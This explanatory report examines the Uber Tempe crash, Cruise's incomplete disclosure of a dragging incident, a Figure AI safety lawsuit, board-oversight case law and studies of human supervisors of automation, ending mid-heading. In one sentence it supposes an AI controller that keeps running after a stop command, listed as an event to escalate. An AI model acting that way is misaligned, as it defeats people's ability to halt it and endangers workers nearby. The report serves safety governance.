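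On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

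The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but also found that Uber had removed several safeguards that could have compensated for it. The software did not allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. When it detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it waited one second before braking in case of a false alarm. If a crash was unavoidable, it did not brake hard just to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking because its radar and Uber's might interfere.

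Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. The second sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator with a tablet. It told investigators that this was an operational decision that let it increase the number of test cars. Other companies, including Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

Removing the second person also removed a likely source of warnings. Uber filmed its operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. The colleague in the next seat was best placed to make such a report. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rule, then retrained nine and dismissed nine. Nobody had reported the operator in the Tempe crash, and investigators found no evidence that Uber had looked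 at her recordings beforehand.

The Tempe centre had 254 operators and 16 supervisors, or about 16 operators per supervisor. Each supervisor could have watched ten minutes of video per operator every week in less than three hours. If the operator had used her phone in the same way on earlier trips, these checks could well have caught it.

Uber's trainers also knew about a hazard that its software did not account for. They prepared operators for jaywalkers by using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Someone needed to tell the people who approved the software about this and ask whether a lone operator was an adequate backup.

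Uber's self-driving group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also responsible for safety. An employee who objected to single-operator testing would therefore have had to persuade the person in charge of the testing.

At least one explicit warning reached senior people. Five days before the crash, an operations manager named Robbie Miller emailed Uber executives and lawyers that the test cars were regularly having accidents and that some operators did not seem properly trained, as The Information reported in December 2018. Uber had enough time to suspend the test programme before the crash, though little time to reorganise it.

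Uber stopped all road tests the day after the crash and resumed them nine months later, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car again and left Volvo's emergency braking on. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, so the company no longer depended on colleagues to report each other. Uber also set up a separate safety department under an experienced manager and moved operator training into it.

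Any employee could now report a concern and ask for testing to be suspended. This is weaker than stop-work authority, because someone else still decides whether to stop. The NTSB concluded that the changes had begun to address the deficiencies. Uber expected its new safety management system to take four to five years to complete.

### Cruise in San Francisco

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman at a crossing in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

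Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told regulators. Cruise (2024) filed the resulting report with the state's utilities commission. Welch (2024) notes in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* that Cruise paid for the report. The lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but none of the regulators. The table gives the main events of the night and the following day.

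| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:29 p.m. | The crash |
| By 10:30 p.m. | Contractors are at the scene; one photographs a trail of blood that shows how far the car moved |
| 2:14 a.m. | The full 45-second video becomes available, but nobody receives a notification for another four hours |
| 3:45 a.m. | The director of systems integrity posts a message about the movement in a chat channel with 77 employees |
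| 6:00 a.m. | A crisis meeting with more than 100 people discusses the dragging |
| 6:25 a.m. | The chief operating officer messages six senior leaders, including chief executive Kyle Vogt |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss the dragging and leave the company's public statement unchanged |
| 10:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, and does not mention the dragging |
| 11:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs the DMV and again does not mention it |
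| 12:40 p.m. | Engineers and safety staff raise the question of grounding the fleet; Vogt and the chief operating officer decide against it |
| 3:30 p.m. | City officials see the full video and ask about the second movement |

News of the dragging reached the top of Cruise within nine hours, and more than 100 employees had heard it before the company briefed NHTSA. But some of the people who most needed the information did not have it. The chief legal officer attended the DMV briefing and says he learned of the dragging only around noon. The vice president for government affairs was on the attendance list for the 6 a.m. meeting, but says she did not know about the dragging when she briefed the mayor's office that morning. An attendance list is therefore poor evidence that someone on it took in a particular fact.

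Other people at the briefings knew about the car's second movement. In a meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing, Cruise's deputy general counsel called it the "biggest issue", and the team drafted an answer in case someone asked. They planned to play the full video and wait for questions. But the engineer sharing the video from home had a poor internet connection and the picture kept freezing, so the regulators could not see the second movement and did not ask about it. Cruise sent NHTSA the video that afternoon, but the DMV did not receive its copy for another ten days.

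Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. NHTSA's order required a description of what happened before, during and after a crash, with a first report due within one day (the current deadline is five days). A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted that report and sent it to two lawyers and the communications director for approval. Both lawyers knew that Cruise's car had moved again. The final text described the other car as "deflecting" the pedestrian instead of "launching" her, but nobody discussed adding the dragging. The paralegal filed the ten-day report, which stated that there was nothing new, without a lawyer's review. Cruise included the dragging in its 30-day report after GM pressed for it.

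The engineers' question about grounding the fleet mattered more for safety, because a car with the same software could drag the next person it trapped, however rare the circumstances. Vogt called the accident an extremely rare event, and he and the chief operating officer thought there was too little data to justify a shutdown. They had some basis for this, because Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without previously injuring a pedestrian. Cruise kept its driverless service running in San Francisco until the suspension three weeks later, and in November it recalled the software on 950 vehicles to correct the fault.

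The two men who made this decision were also dealing with a publicity crisis. Early news stories had wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the first collision, and the company put much of its effort that night into correcting them. Vogt wanted to approve every video and media statement himself. Well into the next afternoon, Cruise's staff were telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, although senior leaders had known since early morning that this was wrong. Cruise disbanded the crisis team less than 24 hours after the crash.

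Quinn Emanuel addressed its report to the boards of Cruise and two related companies. During its review, which began on 25 October, it gave the Cruise and GM boards oral updates. Its instructions covered what Cruise had told regulators, officials and the media, so the firm did not have to establish when the directors first heard about the dragging. A company that investigates a robot accident should also ask when its directors first heard about it, because the answer would show whether its process for reporting to the board works.

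The lawyers blamed poor leadership, weak coordination, mistakes of judgment and an adversarial attitude to regulators. Nobody had taken charge of giving every agency the same facts. The lawyers also concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead, partly because Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video on the same day. However, one interviewee had heard that a participant in the DMV briefing said afterwards that Cruise had "dodged a bullet".

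The report's timeline deserves more trust than its conclusion about intent, because the timeline rests largely on time-stamped messages, while the conclusion depends heavily on what employees told lawyers hired by their own company. On the day it released the report, Cruise disclosed that the Justice Department was investigating, according to Smart Cities Dive. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine to defer prosecution.

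Cruise also agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and California's utilities commission $112,500, up from the $75,000 it had first offered the commission. This brought the total to about $2.1 million. Losing its permit was a much heavier penalty, because Cruise's business was driverless rides. Eleven employees who had been involved in the briefings left, and Cruise cut its workforce by 24%.

### The safety head's lawsuit against Figure AI

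Figure AI makes the humanoid that BMW tried out at Spartanburg. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure dismissed him for warning its executives about dangerous robots. Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were false.

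*Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) quotes Gruendel's lawyer as saying that Gruendel was dismissed in September 2025, days after sending a safety complaint to the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer. Gruendel had warned that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. According to Newsio, the complaint also says that one robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door.

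A court could test part of this account with physical evidence. Engineers can measure how hard a robot's arm strikes and compare the result with published limits for contact with people. They could also measure the depth of the cut in the refrigerator door, if Figure kept it. But this evidence would not prove why Figure dismissed Gruendel, since an employee can be right about a danger and still perform badly in other parts of the job.

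In the lawsuit, Gruendel also says that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures or incident-reporting systems, according to Gizmodo. If so, executives would hear about an event like the damaged door only if someone decided to mention it. Engineers might regard the damage as an ordinary fault in a prototype, and nobody could tell later how often it had happened.

Gruendel also alleges that Figure showed prospective investors a safety plan and later weakened it. A funding round valued the company at $39 billion in September, the month he says he lost his job. Investors in a private company often choose some of its directors. If Figure's investors relied on the plan and the company weakened it without telling them, any directors they chose could have believed that safety measures were in place when they were not.

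Gruendel says his warning reached the chief executive quickly and intact. According to Bloomberg Law, he claims that Figure rejected several of his safety proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market fast. If so, the executives who received his warnings would also have been responsible for the schedule that acting on them could delay. To take the matter further inside the company, he would have had to bypass the chief executive and go to the board.

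### What whistleblower law protects

US federal law gives limited protection to an employee who reports a dangerous robot. The Occupational Safety and Health Act bars employers from punishing workers for complaining about hazards, even if they complain only to the employer. But a worker has just 30 days to file a retaliation complaint with OSHA and cannot sue under the Act if the agency declines to act.

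Another federal law protects employees of vehicle manufacturers who report a safety defect to their employer or the government. It could cover an engineer who reports that a driverless car drags people, but not one who reports a defect in a factory humanoid. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report fraud against shareholders, mainly at publicly traded companies. Figure is private, but Agility's employees should gain this protection if the company completes its plan to go public.

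California law is broader and expressly covers reports inside the company. An employee may disclose a suspected violation to anyone with authority over them, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct it, without first going to their immediate manager. A technician can therefore write directly to the accountable executive. The protection applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, as it is for a head of safety.

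The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a breach of a law or regulation. A warning about a robot may not meet this condition, because a robot that exceeds ISO's voluntary limits on contact may not break any US law. A warning about danger to the company's own staff is more likely to be protected, since employers have a legal duty to keep the workplace safe and a separate section of California's labour code protects complaints about unsafe working conditions. A technician who writes that an unsupported arm could fall on the dismantling crew is therefore better protected than one who writes only that the robot fails an ISO test.

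California also makes it easier to prove retaliation. Once an employee shows that the warning contributed to the dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Since 2024, state law has presumed retaliation if the employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected complaint, although the employer can rebut that presumption. If Gruendel's complaint qualifies, Figure would need solid evidence of poor performance, ideally from before he sent it.

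The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive explicitly covers breaches of EU product-safety law. Companies with at least 50 workers must set up an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Employees may also go straight to the authorities. These deadlines suit an investigation into a product's design, but they are too long to help a crew that plans to dismantle a robot the next day.

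None of these laws requires an executive to accept a warning. A dismissed employee can win compensation or get the job back, but often only years later, and the robot keeps running in the meantime. A company that wants technicians to speak up before an accident also needs stop-work authority, which takes effect immediately and applies whether or not anyone has broken a law.

### Different failures need different remedies

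Uber had information about jaywalkers, distracted operators and disabled brakes in different parts of the organisation, but no safety manager to combine it. Appointing one would have been a sensible remedy at Uber, but Cruise already had safety staff, a crisis team and a written plan for serious incidents. At least one interviewee said that Cruise employees abandoned the plan because it involved too much manual work. More than 200 people joined the online "war room", and each could assume that someone else would tell the regulators.

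Cruise needed one person responsible for confirming that the board and each regulator had received a short list of facts. If Gruendel's account is accurate, this would not have changed the outcome at Figure, because the chief executive already had the facts. Appointing a head of safety, which Uber lacked, would not have been enough either, because Figure had one. Only someone with power over the chief executive, or a safety head whom the chief executive could not dismiss alone, could have overruled the decision.

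Quinn Emanuel recommended that Cruise create a small regulatory team that reports to the chief executive, with oversight by the board. This would help if the chief executive lacked information, but not if the chief executive had it and disagreed. A head of safety could instead meet a board committee regularly without other executives present, and the company could require the committee's consent to dismiss that person. Courts have begun to examine whether directors have their own sources of safety information, notably in a case about Boeing. Direct access could lead directors to settle ordinary engineering disputes, so the company would have to define which events justify it.

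The three cases cannot be used to estimate how often warnings fail, because they became public only when somebody was hurt or lost a job. When an engineer reports a fault and an executive promptly grounds the robots, there is usually no crash investigation or lawsuit to make the warning public. Luu, who summarised the Cruise report, argues that the conduct it condemns is normal in the technology industry, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies. If he is right, many companies with the same habits have avoided a scandal, and those habits alone do not explain what happened to Cruise.

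The cases also do not show that better communication would have prevented the injuries. A second operator might have noticed the woman in Tempe, but might also have been distracted. The lawyers who investigated Cruise traced how news of the accident travelled afterwards. They left others to assess the safety of the cars, so their report does not show whether anyone had foreseen that a car might drag a person.

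Two of the cases involve cars on public roads, and none involves a crew taking a robot apart. Cruise's employees worked remotely and left thousands of written messages, so the lawyers could reconstruct the night almost minute by minute. A factory technician who notices a sagging arm is more likely to tell a supervisor in person than to write a message. Unless one of them records the conversation, an inquiry may never learn that anybody gave a warning.

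## What courts expect of company boards

A warning that a technician gives only in person does not appear in the board's papers, which are the main evidence when shareholders accuse directors of neglecting safety. Most of the case law comes from Delaware, where about two-thirds of the 500 largest US companies are incorporated. Delaware law governs their directors' duties even if the factories are in other states. No Delaware court appears to have ruled on a board's oversight of robots, so the useful decisions concern other dangers, such as contaminated ice cream and faulty aircraft.

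### Why directors have to be informed

Delaware law makes the board responsible for managing the company or directing its management. Directors leave the daily work to executives, but they can't supervise work they know nothing about. They therefore have a duty of oversight, which courts treat as part of the duty of loyalty to the company.

An injured technician can't use this duty to claim compensation, because directors owe it to the company and its shareholders. The company could sue its own directors but seldom chooses to. Shareholders may bring a "derivative" suit on its behalf if they first show that the board could not decide impartially whether to sue. Any money recovered normally goes to the company.

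### Caremark and Stone v. Ritter

Caremark International, a health-care company, pleaded guilty to mail fraud in the 1990s after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. It paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, thought the shareholders' claim was weak, and in 1996 he approved a settlement that tightened the board's supervision but took no money from the directors.

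Allen's account of the board's duties mattered more than the settlement. A board must judge in good faith that the company's reporting system will bring it the right information in time, but it can choose the level of detail. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Delaware Chief Justice Strine (2019) quotes Allen's limit on liability, which is that only "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight" shows bad faith.

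The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The court set out two grounds on which directors can be liable:

- They made no good-faith attempt to set up a reporting system or controls.
- They had such a system but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring the warnings it produced.

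AmSouth's board had approved policies, assigned staff to carry them out and received periodic reports. The court therefore upheld the dismissal of the case, even though the system had failed to prevent the violations.

Both grounds require bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job, so carelessness is not enough. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies do, but they cannot excuse bad faith. Shareholders who sue over a safety failure therefore have to argue that the directors were disloyal.

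### Listeria at Blue Bell

Blue Bell Creameries made ice cream at plants in Texas, Oklahoma and Alabama. In early 2015 an outbreak of listeria, a bacterium that can cause fatal infections, forced the company to recall all its products and lay off more than a third of its workers. Eight people fell ill and three of them died. Jack Marchand, a shareholder, obtained company records and compared what managers knew with what the board's minutes recorded. The table is based on his complaint, which the court had to read in his favour at that stage.

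| Date | What managers knew | What the minutes record |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Samples from the Oklahoma plant had tested positive twice, after five positive tests in 2013 | Nothing about listeria |
| April 2014 | There were more positive tests, and three samples exceeded legal limits for other bacteria | A brief discussion of plant operations and a good report from an environmental regulator |
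| September 2014 | Positive tests were recurring and reached ten for the year | An outside sanitation audit "went well" |
| 19 February 2015 | Texas officials had reported positive samples six days earlier | Nothing about listeria |
| 25 February 2015 | The company had begun a limited recall two days earlier | A short report that regulators were looking into the recall |

The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual and outside audits, and managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The judge concluded that Marchand was really complaining about how well the system worked.

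The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2019. Strine reasoned that general briefings were not a system for monitoring food safety, because managers at any company discuss operations at almost every board meeting. Government inspections did not count either, since the results went to managers. The board had no food-safety committee, no regular time for the subject and no rule requiring managers to bring it safety reports. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold little except ice cream. The ruling only allowed the case to continue, and the parties later settled for $60 million.

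The court also considered whether W.J. Rankin, a director, was independent of the family that ran Blue Bell. He had worked there for 28 years, starting as assistant to the chief executive's father, and the family had led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a college building after him. The lower court considered him independent because he had voted to separate the posts of chief executive and chairman. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that suing a friend is much harder than voting against him. The board had also reversed that vote when the chief executive threatened to resign, with only Rankin and one other director opposing the reversal. At a robot company with a similar board, a safety head who won access to the directors might still find them unwilling to overrule the founder.

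*Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), by the law firm Jones Day, argues that the decision was not a major change. The test was the same as in 2006, but Strine's opinion made clear that a company can comply with safety rules while its board monitors nothing.

### What the court found missing at Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Shareholders sued, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed their claim against the directors to proceed on both grounds. She dismissed the claims against individual executives, according to Fortune (2021).

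According to the shareholders, no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety before the first crash. The audit committee dealt mainly with financial risks. The board did not discuss safety regularly, and no rule required managers to bring it safety reports, so directors heard about safety when managers chose to raise it. Boeing's engineers and managers dealt constantly with the federal aviation regulator, but, as at Blue Bell, these dealings did not amount to board oversight.

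The first crash was also an obvious warning to the directors. According to the complaint, they treated it largely as a public-relations problem and accepted the chief executive's assurances that the aircraft was safe. They held their first call about it more than three weeks after the crash, and attendance was optional. Zurn found that these allegations supported a claim of conscious disregard.

The parties settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra, a legal news site, so the allegations never went to trial. The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing, so the directors lost little. Boeing also agreed to appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns and to add a director with experience in aviation or product safety. Zurn acknowledged that the passengers and their families were the primary victims, but only the company could receive compensation in the case.

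### Officers' duties at McDonald's

In January 2023 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled that corporate officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. The case concerned David Fairhurst, head of human resources at McDonald's until 2019, whom shareholders accused of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself. An officer's duty usually covers only their own area of work, where they must gather information in good faith and report serious warnings to the chief executive or the board.

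About five weeks later Laster dismissed the claims against the directors, because they had responded to the warnings with steps such as hiring consultants and revising the company's policies. Since the directors faced no serious risk of liability, they could decide whether the company should sue Fairhurst. The case against him therefore ended too, and no one had to pay damages under the duty that the earlier ruling had established.

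At a robot company, the duty would probably apply to an accountable executive or safety head who is a corporate officer. If a technician tells that officer that the brakes on a whole series of robots are failing, the officer may not knowingly fail to act on the warning. An engineer or shift supervisor is normally not an officer, so the company has to create the same obligation through its own rules. Later in 2023 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that the former president of Segway, which makes electric scooters, had failed to deal with falling sales and unpaid bills. It held that ordinary business problems do not support such a claim.

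### Questions for a robot company's board

The decisions suggest questions that a robot company's directors could settle before an accident, though they don't prescribe a particular committee or report. The first question is which risks are central to the business. A firm that sells one model of humanoid resembles Blue Bell, because one gruesome injury could end its sales. For a carmaker that uses thousands of robot arms, a court might see car safety as central and injuries to technicians as one workplace risk among many.

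Deaths of employees can also support a claim against directors. After an explosion killed 29 miners at Massey Energy in 2010, Strine, then a judge of the Court of Chancery, thought shareholders had a plausible case because the company had repeatedly broken mine-safety law. Such lawbreaking makes a claim much stronger. In 2022 the same court dismissed a suit against the directors of the software company SolarWinds over a cyberattack, partly because shareholders had not shown that the company broke the law. A board that tolerates repeated lockout violations is therefore more exposed to a claim than one whose robot injures someone in a way that no rule covers. This distinction does not matter to the people near the robot, so directors would do better to treat any machine that could kill as central, whether or not a rule covers the danger.

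Directors also have to decide what should be reported to them routinely. Holland & Knight's *Recent Delaware Decision Highlights Heightened Board Oversight Requirements in Caremark Cases* (2021) advises boards to match their committees' duties and regular reports to the risks inherent in the business. For robots, a quarterly report could cover injuries, near misses, bypassed safeguards, overdue repairs and the hours technicians spend within reach of the machines. It should include bad results as well as good ones, since Blue Bell's directors heard about a favourable audit but not about the positive listeria tests. A report organised around production would probably omit retirement, so it should also list the robots due for dismantling and name the person in charge of dismantling each one.

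The board should hear about some events before its next scheduled meeting. These include a death or life-threatening injury, a robot that moves after technicians have locked it out, an AI controller that keeps going after a stop command, and a decision by executives to keep robots running against the safety head's advice. A rule covering that last event would have brought Cruise's decision not to ground its fleet before the directors. The board should set this list in advance, because executives have reasons during a crisis to consider an event less serious than it is.

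Finally, the board has to decide whether the safety head can report to it without going through the chief executive. Boeing's directors relied on their chief executive's word after the first crash, and Figure AI's former safety head says the company dismissed him days after he complained to its chief executive. No Delaware decision requires a separate reporting route, and the law gives directors little reason to create one, because courts have dismissed claims when managers deliberately hid problems from the board. The reason to create one is safety, since a robot is just as dangerous when the board has been deceived about it.

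### Do these cases make anyone safer?

Shareholders rarely win claims that directors failed to oversee their company. Strine repeats the courts' own description of such a claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Faulty ignition switches in General Motors cars contributed to many deaths, but the Court of Chancery dismissed the claim against the company's directors in 2015 because GM had a system for reporting risks to the board. The shareholders argued that the system should have been better, but that was not enough to sustain their claim.

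Claims have nevertheless survived motions to dismiss more often since 2019. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, describe that decision as one of a series on product safety, and Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* adds cases about a drug company and an auto-parts maker. Once a claim survives, shareholders gain access to internal documents and witnesses, and defendants often prefer to settle. In July 2025, a trial over Facebook's handling of users' privacy ended on its second day with a settlement, later put at $190 million. That September, the Court of Chancery allowed a claim to proceed that leaders of Regions Financial, a bank, had knowingly let it continue charging unlawful overdraft fees. Neither case involved physical injury, and the Facebook case settled before the court ruled on the directors' conduct.

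Recent legislation makes it harder for shareholders to enforce these expectations. Since March 2025, Delaware law has mostly limited the records shareholders can demand before they sue to formal documents, such as minutes and board papers. Boeing's shareholders had obtained more than 600,000 pages. Under the new law, shareholders will find it harder to discover a warning that managers didn't pass to the board. Companies can also reincorporate in another state. Tesla, where a technician says a robot arm injured him during dismantling, became a Texas corporation in 2024. Texas now lets companies require shareholders to own as much as 3% of the stock before bringing a derivative suit. Tesla adopted the full 3%, a stake worth tens of billions of dollars.

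A more basic criticism is that courts examine the board's process and not the safety of the product. A company could have a diligent committee and a badly designed robot, so a court's approval of a board's reporting system is poor evidence that the robots are safe. Judges have good reasons to limit themselves to process, since they are not engineers and almost any decision looks reckless after a fatal accident. Other laws deal with the machine itself.

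Boards may also respond by accumulating records of their oversight. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) suggests that, in litigation, documenting oversight may matter even more than the oversight itself. Courts may demand little of boards. For example, two of SolarWinds's board committees were responsible for cybersecurity, but the full board allegedly did not discuss it for more than two years, and the directors still won in court.

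Written reports have some value because they can be used as evidence against directors as well as in their defense. Once directors receive a report that robots have moved twice during lockout, they can no longer claim that nobody informed them, and doing nothing could amount to conscious disregard. Their legal risk is lower if they never read the report, since carelessness is not bad faith. A board can reduce this problem by recording its decision on each serious warning, who must act and when the board will check.

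Boeing's later history shows that a board committee does not guarantee safety. The board created one for aerospace safety in 2019. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, because the aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. We cannot tell from one accident whether the committee prevented others, but a board can evidently miss a manufacturing defect even when it has a committee, a reporting system and strong reasons to pay attention.

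### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promises internal controls on its AI models, an internal team to check those controls, assessments by an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

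According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the committee is to receive reports from the people who operate the controls and from internal and external auditors. This gives directors several sources besides the chief executive. The committee must also ensure that the company fixes any problems, which goes further than the Delaware test.

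Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The four commitments also set no deadline for telling the committee about an incident. They name cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, but not injuries caused by robots. A firm that buys a model from one of the signatories and installs it in a humanoid has made no commitment under the accord.

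The accord could still matter in a Delaware court, because a signatory that had publicly called these controls critical to safety but never formed the committee would struggle to show that its directors had made a good-faith effort. A robot company could copy the arrangement by having an outside engineer inspect its lockout practice and its robots' stop functions, then report directly to the board's committee.

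### Directors' duties in Australia

Most Australian states and territories place a direct safety duty on directors and senior executives. Under the country's model work health and safety law, they must exercise "due diligence" to ensure that the company meets its own duties to workers and others. They must keep their knowledge of safety up to date, understand the hazards of the business and provide enough money and staff to control them. They must also ensure that the company has a way to receive reports of incidents and hazards and respond promptly, and verify that people use these resources and processes.

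This last step addresses boards that collect documents without checking what happens in practice. A director who approves a lockout procedure must take reasonable steps to find out whether technicians follow it. The regulator can prosecute even if nobody has been hurt, and it does not have to prove bad faith. New South Wales and Western Australia forbid insurance against the fines, whereas insurers paid on behalf of Boeing's directors.

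New Zealand has a similar law. In November 2024 a trial court there convicted Tony Gibson, a former chief executive of Ports of Auckland, of failing to exercise due diligence under it, and later fined him NZ$130,000. A container had crushed a worker under a crane during a night shift in 2020. The port had rules requiring people to stay away from working cranes, but the night crews did not always follow them. As chief executive, Gibson was better placed than an outside director to learn what happened at night. But crews dismantling robots also work near suspended loads, and under such a law their company's executives could not rely on a written exclusion zone without checking that people stayed out of it.

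## Experiments on people who supervise robots or switch them off

An executive who must check that night crews stay clear of a crane could also check whether the person assigned to watch a robot would notice a fault and stop the robot in time. Psychologists have studied parts of this problem for decades, mostly in laboratories with students and other volunteers. The participants were seldom near a machine that could hurt them, and none of the experiments described here involved a crew dismantling a robot.

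### What an overseer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a template for organisations to record the competence, discretion, responsibilities and place in the hierarchy of each person they assign to oversee an AI system. For a technician who watches a robot arm for sagging, the entries would show whether they can recognise a failing brake, may stop the line without asking, have this duty in writing, and know which manager to call.

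The framework also divides oversight into five steps. The relevant information must reach the overseer, who must notice it, interpret it correctly, and have the authority, skill and willingness to act on it. The intervention must then work in the circumstances. Oversight fails if any step fails. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, oversight would succeed only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

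*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) points out that fatigue and poor working conditions can make overseers less effective even if they meet all the formal requirements. It adds that attackers might threaten, bribe or deceive them. In a robot plant, for example, someone could forge a manager's message ordering a restart, so a technician should confirm the order through a second channel.

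Gaube and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The template can therefore expose gaps in a plan, but these were exercises on paper and did not test whether it prevents injuries.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Later researchers found the same decline in many other monitoring tasks, and Gaube and colleagues list it among the basic limits on human oversight.

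Reliable automation adds another problem, which psychologists call complacency. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had non-pilots steer and manage fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers also had to catch any engine fault the system missed. They caught far fewer of these faults when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. When monitoring the engines was their only task, the volunteers caught most of the faults.

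This result suggests that a robot supervisor's other duties matter as much as the length of the shift. The floor operator in the Shanghai laboratory and Uber's lone operator in Tempe both had to divide their attention between supervising and other duties.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki object that a missed fault does not prove complacency. Someone with several tasks should look less often at a machine that seldom fails, and will then miss some faults even with a perfect way of dividing attention. If Moray and Inagaki are right, a company that punishes supervisors for every missed fault is blaming them for how it designed the job.

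Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. This is the best reason to think that the laboratory findings apply to trained technicians, though most of the experts in those studies worked in aviation.

People may also lose skills they no longer practise. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2025 study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. After AI assistance became routine at their centres, the doctors found precancerous growths less often when they worked without it. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the decline. A technician who relies on diagnostic software to find worn brakes could lose the ability to detect them by touch or sound, and the software may no longer work once the crew has disconnected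 the robot's sensors.

### How many robots one person can watch

In *Scaling Effects in Multi-Robot Control* (2008), Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues asked people to search a simulated disaster site with 4, 8 or 12 robots. The participants chose paths for the robots and looked for victims through the robots' cameras. They performed best with 8 robots, but their workload rose with each increase in the number of robots.

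This result shows that adding robots can reduce the total work done as well as the attention each robot receives. These participants steered their robots, so the result does not establish how many robots one person can supervise when the robots mostly run themselves.

Researchers often estimate the limit from two times. The neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can run acceptably without attention, and the interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to deal with it:

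maximum number of robots ≈ NT ÷ IT + 1

If a robot can run alone for five minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, one person could in theory supervise 11 robots. But if a robot works close to people, a fault could injure someone within two seconds, and the supervisor needs ten seconds to understand the scene and respond, the formula gives 1.2. Even one supervisor per robot would then be too slow to prevent the injury, so the robot needs a barrier or an automatic stop. The formula also assumes that the supervisor notices every request for help at once, so a company should treat the result as an upper limit and measure both times on its own robots.

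### Following a robot that has already failed

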